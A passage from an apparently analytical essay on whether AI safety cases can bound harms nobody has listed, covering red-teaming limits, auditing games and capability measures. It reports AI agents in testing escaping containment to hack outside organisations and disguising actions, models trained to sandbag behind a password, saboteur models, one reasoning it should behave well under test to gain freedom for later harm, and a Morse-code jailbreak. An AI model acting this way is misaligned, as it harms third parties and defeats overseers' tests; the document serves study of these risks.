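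The lists fit these cases even less well when judged by actor and target. With a list organised by misuse domain, assessors start with a person who wants to cause harm and estimate how much the model would help. In these cases nobody wanted to attack Hugging Face, the software project or the security company. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations "require continuous human direction" or are limited by the attention and coordination of human attackers. Some lists include loss of control, which comes closer, but naming a domain does not identify the routes within it. OpenAI had also put the undermining of safeguards in its lower tier, without thresholds.

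Both readings are right about part of the record, but those parts do not matter equally to an inability argument. An unlisted motive does little to weaken such an argument, because a test of hacking skill gives the same result whatever the skill is used for. A model that could not exploit software flaws could not have carried out this attack on Hugging Face, whatever its motive. The tests were also meant to find out how capable the models were, so the incidents did not refute a finished argument that the models were incapable.

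Coordination is a more serious problem because assessors often measure one agent at a time, as OpenAI meant to do with ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it were very long-lived. For example, an agent working alone learns nothing from an experiment that ends its run, but the other agents in a group can learn from it and continue. A developer could correctly find that a single agent fails a proxy task and still be wrong about what several hundred agents can do together.

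The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

An inability argument rests on the results of capability tests, so a developer cannot use it to show that running those tests is safe. The developer needs a separate argument for that, usually about containment, and needs it when it knows least about the new model. Anthropic now says that testing environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models.

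The closest thing to an unlisted technique was a sequence of steps in the attack that OpenAI describes as a creative use of "combinations of publicly available tools in unexpected ways". This is a small example of the problem with long plans made of harmless-looking steps, though the sequence was used to carry out a familiar kind of attack. None of the published cases involved a wholly new kind of harm.

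The agents showed some originality within that familiar kind of attack. Within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July, they were exploiting a different, previously unknown software flaw. A red team that listed only known flaws would have missed it, although a test of the general skill of finding flaws could still have shown the danger. These incidents do not show whether an AI system could also devise a kind of harm that no expert has described.

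### Cases that nobody detected

The published cases can include only behaviour that somebody noticed, often some time after it happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company did not find it until July. It was able to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. At WorkOS, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system only after the tool had finished copying the data.

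These discoveries mostly depended on signs of ordinary hacking, such as strange network traffic. In its review, Anthropic mainly looked for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, as OpenAI's models had. This was a good way to find more incidents of that kind, but it would probably have missed a harm that involved no such connection. The search tools also make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in 96 transcripts that agents had disguised some of their actions, and they know that their search missed other cases.

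As with reports of human misuse, uneven detection can make familiar incidents look more common than they are. Suppose that agents cause ten familiar incidents and ten unfamiliar ones, and that companies detect 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second. The public record would show eight familiar incidents and one unfamiliar incident. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why a record full of known techniques is weak evidence that agents have found no others.

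Companies also decide which of the detected cases to publish. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that laboratories may not report every incident they identify, and cites an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that related incidents had "been happening for a while". California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK. The alleged losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

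Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the day AISI published its findings. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic announced a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without permission. However, METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

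Independent investigators could reduce the reporting problem if companies let them publish freely. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the company's August report, although the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have access to Anthropic's systems comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This helps with incidents that a company would prefer not to discuss, but less with behaviour that neither the company nor METR thinks to look for.

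The record could also overstate the danger in ordinary use. Most of these agents ran without the usual safeguards, and many had tasks that were impossible or seemed so. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's set-up and instructions. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

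The rates in different tests vary too much to give a general figure. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, and the two organisations used different models, tasks and definitions of an incident. A safety case cannot use either rate as the value of the unlisted term u.

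## Can open-ended red-teaming put a limit on harms that no one has listed?

Open-ended red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people look for any serious harm or unexpected capability instead of working through a fixed list. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to do some. If testers find a new harm, the developer can add it to the threat model and try to fix it. If they find nothing, the developer may want to conclude that little is left to find, and so put a limit on the unlisted term u. That conclusion is much harder to justify, because an empty search supports it only if the search would probably have found a harm that was there.

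Testers can miss a harm even when they know what kind to look for. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that Song, Xue and colleagues drafted with comments from more than 100 conference participants, gives the example of an AI system that consistently explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release. Bomb-making is an obvious thing to test for, but apparently nobody had tried asking in Morse code. The document concludes that current tests cannot in general rule out a harmful capability, even one that assessors have named in advance.

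### How people search without a list

The simplest method is to give experts access to a model and let them investigate whatever looks odd. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming a prototype filter for its models without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for almost any request. These experts could try any method, but they were all looking for that one kind of failure.

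Some developers also run bounty programmes, which reward members of the public for reporting flaws. These programmes bring in people with knowledge that the developer's own staff lack. But a developer usually has to say in advance what it will pay for, so most reports are of failures it has already described.

AI systems can now do much of the searching. In automated capability discovery, one model invents tasks, tries them on another model and uses the results to choose the next tasks. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from short written instructions called seeds. An AI agent turns each seed into a long conversation with the model under test, and the tool scores the transcripts for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to detect that they were being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced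 a method that searches for whole categories of user requests that make a model act out of character.

Open-ended red-teaming tools do find behaviors that nobody had asked about. An agent that Anthropic built to test its Claude 4 models found a surprising, though not catastrophic, tendency to drift into spiritual language in long conversations, which the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

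However, the seeds are themselves a list, and they affect what the tool finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator summaries of Petri's conversations with models that had hidden behaviours. The summaries helped it spot models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without Petri. But it recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 without Petri. Many of the default seeds concern opportunities for sabotage, and the investigator spent much of its effort on ideas from the summaries. It questioned the models roughly a third as often as it did without the summaries.

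Most published safety tests are less open than Petri. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) classified 210 of them. Of these, 170 test for known risks in ways fixed beforehand, and 33 look for new examples of risks that people already expect. Only two could reveal behaviour that nobody had foreseen. One uses language models to write the tests, and the other puts several AI agents together to observe how they influence one another.

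### Hiding a flaw to see who finds it

Researchers can measure how good a search is with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its training scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model worked out its hidden objective.

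People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, therefore used AI agents instead, which could start afresh each time. In the game that Marks and colleagues had designed, an investigator agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early theory. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop them.

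A second agent looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read through the many transcripts it produced. One reader of the post commented that the agents had missed code written to cheat its tests and deliberate underperformance on research, which the reader considered among the most dangerous planted behaviours.

Three later trials varied how well the flaw was hidden:

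| Trial | What was hidden | Who searched, and for how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, December 2025 | Underperformance in two of five models | A team of three or four people, for 160 person-hours and then 80 more | One of five models judged correctly, then two of five |
| *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, January 2026 | Sabotage in three of five models, with no attempt to conceal it | One person working with an AI agent, for up to two hours | All five judged correctly; the agent alone exposed one of three saboteurs |
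| *AuditBench*, February 2026 | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | An AI agent, allowed about 19,000 words of work and ten guesses | 35.5% found by chatting alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

The investigators who did worst faced skilled opponents. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom worked at AISI, had a red team train two models to score badly unless the prompt contained a password. The red team also gave harmless models strange habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators. In the first round, the investigators missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three harmless ones, a worse result than random guessing would give on average.

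In the second round they could train the models themselves, and this exposed the underperforming model they had missed. Training on a single correct worked example restored both models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at identifying it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, can't support any statistical guarantee.

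The successful audit had an easier target. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds, and the auditor chose the worst to read. The AI agent recorded clear examples of sabotage by all three models. For two of them, it lost these examples when it combined thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores, because the harmless models also behaved erratically.

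Sheshadri and colleagues found that success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had then been penalised for confessing during further training. No tool raised the success rate on this group by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chatting. A developer therefore can't assume that an audit method will have the same detection rate on the next model.

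A planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one. Narrow training can leave traces inside a model that interpretability tools pick up, whereas a flaw that developed gradually might be more diffuse. Investigators also keep looking because they know there is probably something to find, and in two of the three later trials they knew what sort of flaw it was. The games are harder than real audits in other ways. A red team can train a model directly to behave deceptively, which leaves no written reasoning to catch, and it can add decoys. Taylor and colleagues think that real underperformance might be easier to detect if the model had to reason its way to underperforming, or harder if the model adapted to the investigators' methods.

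A more basic difficulty with unlisted harms is that someone has to think of a flaw to plant it. These games therefore measure how often one group of researchers finds flaws that another group imagined, and they reveal little about flaws that neither group could imagine.

Most of the games also test what a model is inclined to do, whereas an inability argument depends on what the model could do if it, or its user, tried. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". It made a trustworthiness argument, citing audits of this kind as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company. The trial on underperformance comes closer to testing inability, because its planted flaw was a hidden capability.

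Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious unlisted flaw, and that an audit finds such flaws 58% of the time, as in the best *AuditBench* result. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%, ignoring false alarms. With a detection rate of 35.5%, it falls only to 6.7%. To lower it to 0.1%, the audit would have to find about 99% of such flaws. The January 2026 audit found every planted flaw, but there were only three and nobody had tried to hide them, so it can't establish a rate that high.

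### What a clean record implies

Instead of judging an audit as a whole, assessors can count individual tests. Kaplan and Garrick's method gave a 95% upper limit of about 3/T after T years without an accident, and the same arithmetic works for tests. After n independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on the probability p of a failure in each test follows the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% per use. A popular model might have 10 million uses in a short time, and at that rate 10,000 of them would be failures.

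To show that those 10 million uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, a developer would need about 30 million clean tests. To show that the chance of even one catastrophe in the same number of uses is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 30 billion, because the rate per use would have to be below one in 10 billion.

The tests also have to be independent, and red-teamers' attempts usually aren't. If 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 ideas, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. Nobody can turn 3,000 hours of expert work directly into a failure rate either, because an hour doesn't correspond to one test and experts who share methods will often try the same things.

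When testers do find failures, they can use the pattern of their findings to estimate what remains. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says that the chance of the next finding being of a new type is about

f₁/n

where n is the number of findings so far and f₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. Suppose testers have 400 findings, and 12 of them are the only one of their type. The chance that the next finding is of a new type is then about 12/400, or 3%. To see why, imagine shuffling the 400 findings and looking at the last one. It would be new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the pile, which is true of 12 findings out of 400.

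The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. He compared fuzzing to an ecologist's search for new species. A species might be, for example, a distinct path that an input makes the software follow through its code. If the fuzzer has found no bugs so far, and any bug would show up as a new species, then the chance that the next input reveals a bug is no higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. Engineers can use this limit to decide when further testing is no longer worthwhile.

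Fuzzing suits the method because a computer can record exactly which code each input ran. With a language model, somebody has to decide whether two findings belong to the same type. If the types are broad, few will appear only once and the estimate will be low, but narrower types could give a much higher estimate from the same 400 findings. However the types are defined, 3% is only the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new type. It might come from one missing type that accounts for 3% of findings or from 300 missing types that account for 0.01% each.

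Both methods reveal little about behaviour far rarer than the tests could detect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such rare behaviour. They noticed that a model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a small chance of answering it. They measured this chance for each request, either by making the request repeatedly or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer. They then tracked how the chance for the most effective requests grew as they sampled more requests, and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests.

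To illustrate the projection, suppose the best request in a typical batch of 100 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the best in a batch of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it shrinks by a quarter again each time the batch grows tenfold. It would be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000, so the best request in the largest batch would succeed about 2% of the time. A developer could foresee this problem without having seen any harmful answer.

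Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts underestimated the danger about a third of the time. The method improves on simply reporting that nothing went wrong, and it could help to estimate the probability of a listed route. It can't estimate u, because the researchers had to specify the harmful behaviour before they could measure how often each request produced it.

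### When the arithmetic no longer applies

All of these calculations assume that tests resemble real use. Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their simulated real requests from the same source, and assumed that attackers would not adapt to the model. But Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. People will also use the model in situations that nobody thought to test.

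For known risks, assessors can partly correct for this. Yu and colleagues multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how common that request is in real conversations. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxic language. Requests involving hate or toxic language are also more common in practice, so the estimated rate of harmful answers is about seven in 100,000 conversations for hate, compared with one in 100,000 for self-harm. Assessors can't make this correction for a kind of request that no one has thought of, because they have no figure for how common it is.

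The rule of three also treats each test as a random draw, but a system that plans could choose to behave well in 3,000 tests and then cause harm at the first real opportunity, which would make the 0.1% limit meaningless. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained reasoned in roughly this way. When someone told it to release another AI model without permission, it considered that this might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later, and it refused. An assessor who counted only actions would have recorded a pass. The auditors could see the danger because the model wrote out its reasoning and did not try to hide its aims.

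The calculations also leave out severity. The Good–Turing estimate counts a harmless oddity, like the "spiritual bliss" conversations, the same as a route to catastrophe. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. Four hundred minor findings may provide very little evidence about how bad the worst undiscovered one would be.

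Finally, testers can count only the failures they recognise. One of the *AuditBench* models became more excitable as a conversation went on. The transcript summaries described this plainly, but the AI investigator took it for flattery and reported the wrong behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that it is hard to think of the right theory, though easy to check one against the evidence. If testers recognise only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean tests support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. Researchers can measure how often investigators correctly identify excitability, but they can't do that for a harm that no one yet understands.

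### How large a gap can a red team make up?

A defender of red-teaming can reply that testers don't have to find every route. Under Clymer and colleagues' sixth premise, they only have to be good enough at finding routes compared with the users and the system itself. They also have advantages over an outside attacker, such as being able to examine the model's internals and training data. Anthropic found that tools for examining both were key to solving the hidden-objective game. Testers can also retrain the model, which in the trial by Taylor and colleagues brought out abilities that weeks of questioning had not.

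Testers can also get help from other companies. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and Anthropic said OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay, recommends building many largely independent checks, including red-teaming. If three independent checks each miss 40% of flaws, only 6.4% will get past all three. If the checks share blind spots, the figure could stay close to 40%. The *AuditBench* results give some support to both possibilities, because Petri and ordinary chatting were good at finding different behaviours, but no tool helped much with the hardest models.

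The developer's greatest advantage over attackers may be the number of attempts it can make. A team that makes N independent attempts has a 95% chance of finding a route that each attempt has a 3/N chance of finding. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in a year, while the developer's automated tools make a million. A route that each attacker attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding is a serious threat, since the attackers together have about a 63% chance of finding it. The developer has a 95% chance of finding the same route if each of its attempts has even a 3 in a million chance of success. Each of its attempts can therefore be about 33 times less likely to succeed than an attacker's, and the developer will still probably find the route.

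These figures are invented, but they show what the reply depends on. If the testers are as skilled as the attackers, they need about three times as many attempts to reach 95%. Any gap in skill multiplies the number they need. No number of attempts will find a route that depends on an idea the testers and their tools could never produce, because their chance per attempt is zero.

The reply is therefore fairly strong against human attackers. Only a small share of users want to cause a catastrophe, and a developer can run more attempts than they can. It can also give its testers a version of the model without safeguards, so they get at least as much help from it as an attacker would. The reply is weaker against a well-funded state, which could match the developer's effort and might know methods that the developer doesn't.

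Against an AI system that does its own searching, the reply holds only while the system is no better at finding routes than the testers and the AI tools they trust, or is better by a margin small enough for the testers to make up with extra attempts. Once the system is clearly better, it is also the testers' best helper, but it may withhold its best ideas. In *AuditBench*, the investigator was the stronger model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer than the Llama 3.3 models it was investigating, still missed nearly two-thirds of the planted behaviours when it could only chat with them. None of the trials described here tested investigators against a system more capable than they were.

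Developers could measure directly how much a red team misses. They could give the red team and the AI system the same test environment, ask each separately to find ways to reach a harmless goal that the rules are supposed to block, and count the routes that only the system finds. If the system found 20 routes and the red team had found them all, it could still miss as many as 14% of the system's routes in future, because 20 is a small sample. With 300 routes, the limit would fall to 1%. The limit would hold only if the system tried its hardest, and the developer would have to repeat the exercise for each new model, since a better planner might find routes that the last one couldn't.

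An accidental comparison of this kind took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board. The agents found a route that the engineers who had just repaired the test environment had missed. The comparison was not a fair one, because those engineers were not a dedicated red team.

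## Can a general measure of capability stand in for the missing list?

A developer who doubts that anyone can complete the list may instead measure the system's general ability with a proxy, such as the length of task it can complete. The developer then argues that every route to a harm of a given size, listed or not, requires at least a certain level of general ability, and that the system falls below that level.

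A general measure of capability can stand in for the missing list only if the developer knows the minimum level needed to carry out an unlisted route to harm. The measure must also track ability on untested tasks, because nobody has tested whether the model can carry out a route that isn't listed.

Chess gives some reason for hope. Players have ratings based on their past results, and a player rated d points below an opponent should score on average

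1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 400 points lower should therefore score about 9%. Anyone who knows the two ratings can make this forecast without listing a single move. The stronger player will win some games with ideas that the weaker one never considered, and the ratings already take this into account.

The forecast depends on both players having ratings, which they earned in many games under the same rules. In an inability argument, the system's opponent is the difficulty of causing the harm, and no record of past games exists from which to rate it. Assessors can estimate how hard the listed routes are, but then they are relying on the list again. Write a for the system's ability, L for the difficulty of the easiest listed route, and M for the difficulty of the easiest route of all. M can't be greater than L, so

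M − a ≤ L − a

Safety depends on the true margin, but assessors can estimate the margin only for the routes they have listed. A missing route can make the true margin smaller than this estimate, but not larger.

We can use human history to set a minimum level of dangerous capability without a list. Many people have wanted to cause great harm, and very few have managed it. A system that is worse than an ordinary adult at everything relevant would probably give them little help. This is a good reason to agree with Clymer and colleagues that GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the comparison doesn't apply to current systems, because they know far more than any one person and can run as hundreds of copies at once.

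### How well the available measures predict

The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and typically about four people attempt each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's figure instead. METR then fits a curve for each system:

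log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chess formula has the same form, with the difference between two ratings on the right-hand side. Human time takes the place of the opponent's rating.

The measure predicts well on software tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 AI models on a larger suite, most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian tested several statistical models on held-out groups of tasks and found that the time a task takes humans is, overall, a strong predictor of how hard it is for AI systems. But between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder than shorter ones.

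Outside software, the time a task takes humans predicts AI success much less well. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a low correlation between the two in understanding videos, and another that found human time had little predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves.

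Such findings have led some critics to argue that the measure overstates what AI systems can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If he is right, an inability argument based on time horizons could be conservative, because the system would be less capable in practice than its score suggests.

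That reassurance applies only to routes that resemble the messy work Naam describes. Developers can most easily train a system on tasks that a computer can check. Many steps in a cyberattack are like this, since a program can test whether a break-in worked. For such routes, the benchmark may be a fair guide to the system's ability, or may even underestimate it.

The broader Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks by giving each benchmark a difficulty and each model a single score. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, Epoch does not tie the score to anything outside the benchmarks, which lets it combine very different tests but makes the result harder to interpret. This matters for an inability argument because nobody knows what score a system would need to cause a catastrophe. A single score can also hide an unusual strength, since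 a system that is excellent at chemistry and poor at law may score the same as one that is average at both.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a practical measure because the developer knows it before the model exists and the model can't lower it by underperforming. Clymer and colleagues mention that developers could forecast capabilities by extrapolating from compute. But a fixed amount of compute does not set a ceiling on ability. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a model with 14 billion parameters answered 69.8% of questions correctly, while one with 405 billion answered 68.3%. The smaller model was distilled, meaning that its developers had trained it on the output of a more capable model, so its own training compute would not have predicted this result.

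Better methods also raise the ability that a given amount of compute produces. After working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at almost twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. If the finding is right, a compute limit that was safe in 2025 could already be out of date.

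#### Predicting success question by question

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks can be predicted. They defined 18 scales, covering fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual a question is. An AI system used written rules to rate how much each of 16,108 questions demanded on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and trained a program to predict from the ratings whether each model would succeed.

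A standard score for such predictions measures how often the program gave a question the model answered correctly a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. It did so about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81% on tasks it had not seen in training, and 75% when it had not seen any part of the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question.

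This success could help a company choose a model for a new job, but a safety case needs much more. The program still ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly on unfamiliar benchmarks, and its accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Zhou and colleagues also had few questions hard enough to challenge the best models, and few tasks that required a model to act, observe the result and adapt. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

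To apply the method to a route, an assessor must also rate the route's demands, and nobody can do this for a route they haven't thought of. For such a route, they could rate only a demand that all routes share, such as stealth, if there is one.

#### Tests of planning

METR's time horizon is partly the kind of planning test that Clymer and colleagues propose, because an agent can't finish a long task without keeping to a plan. But METR tells the agent what to achieve, and a system looking for an unlisted route to harm must also decide what is worth trying.

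METR added tasks closer to this in November 2026. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is similar to red teaming, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays *MIT Technology Review*'s account.

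The models' failure to design useful evaluations is some evidence for the sixth premise of the inability argument, since it suggests that METR's staff were still better than the models at one kind of open-ended design. It is weaker evidence that the models can't find a harmful route, because METR's staff wanted designs good enough to use, while an attacker can discard a hundred bad ideas and keep one. Even if METR had rejected all 30 designs it reviewed, the true share of useful ones could be as high as 10%. An attacker with good judgment can also choose among the ideas himself and use the models only to produce them and carry them out.

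### One long plan, tried many times

Suppose that assessors do have an accurate time horizon. They still have to turn it into a probability of harm. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to do this. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The time horizon h is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

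S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A system with a 16-hour horizon would complete an 80-hour plan, which is five half-lives long, about 3% of the time. A developer might see this as inability. But if someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.031)^100 ≈ 96%

This calculation assumes, above all, that failures go unnoticed and use up no resources. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the whole effort, the chance of eventual success falls to about 39%. If half of all failures lead to discovery, it falls to about 6%. Detection is therefore a powerful protection, but a developer who relies on its own monitoring for detection is making a control argument. Plans also differ in the resources they need. A hundred attempts at an 80-hour plan amount to 8,000 hours of human work, which is feasible when software does the work but much less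 so when each attempt uses up laboratory materials.

The attempts must also be independent, and the evidence suggests that they often aren't. When an AI system attempted the same METR task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent attempts would have done so in only about 60%. At the extreme, a 3% success rate could mean that the system always completes 3% of 80-hour plans and never completes the rest. Trying one plan 100 times would then still give only a 3% chance of success.

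That limit protects against an attacker who keeps trying the same plan. If he tries 100 different plans, and each has an independent 3% chance of being one the system can complete, his overall chance is back to 96%. His chance is lower if the plans share a weak point, but someone looking for a gap in the defences has every reason to vary the plan.

#### Which curve to trust

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is lower, and Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave a typical value of about 0.6. With a falling rate, AI systems would do better on very long tasks than his earlier formula predicts.

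The figures for a system with a 16-hour horizon vary greatly with the choice of curve. The last column uses the type of curve that METR fits, with an illustrative slope of 0.8.

| Length of plan | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 3% | 16% | 22% |
| 800 hours | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.07% | 4% |

An 800-hour plan would be no cause for concern under the constant rate, but about one attempt in 24 would succeed under METR's type of curve. Ord reports that METR's type fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but that the data aren't enough to tell which is right at the extremes. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so any figure for 800 hours is an extrapolation.

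The falling failure rate has another explanation, which Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task but is lower on some tasks than on others, nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the low-rate group. The average success rate then falls more slowly than it would if all tasks were alike. This makes the agent's failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant within each task.

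Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of METR's type with a slope of 1 or less can always arise in this way. He then used repeated attempts at the same tasks to separate the two explanations, and found no evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. In METR's older data, the five most capable models showed signs of a rising rate. With the newer data, that result disappeared when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao stresses that his conclusions rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

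More importantly for an inability argument, a system's average success rate across tasks can be a poor guide to its success rate on the best available task. If some 80-hour plans suit the system much better than others, a good planner will choose one of those, and his chance of success could then be far above the 16% or 22% in the table.

The 1% horizon is also more useful for assessing misuse than METR's usual figures, the 50% and 80% horizons, because some attackers can tolerate many failures. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 1% horizon would be about 106 hours with a constant failure rate and about 376 hours with the Weibull curve. The 80% horizon matters more to people who want reliable help, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

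### Would failing the easiest routes be enough?

Goemans and colleagues advise covering at least the easiest risk models, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system can't carry out even these, they write, "it is unlikely that there is another area of high concern". This reasoning, if sound, would extend test results to routes nobody has tested.

The rule is sensible when routes require different amounts of the same skill. For example, a system that can't find simple software flaws is unlikely to find subtle ones. But for the rule to cover every unlisted route, the easiest listed route must also be about as easy as any unlisted one, and tasks must have roughly the same order of difficulty for the system as for people.

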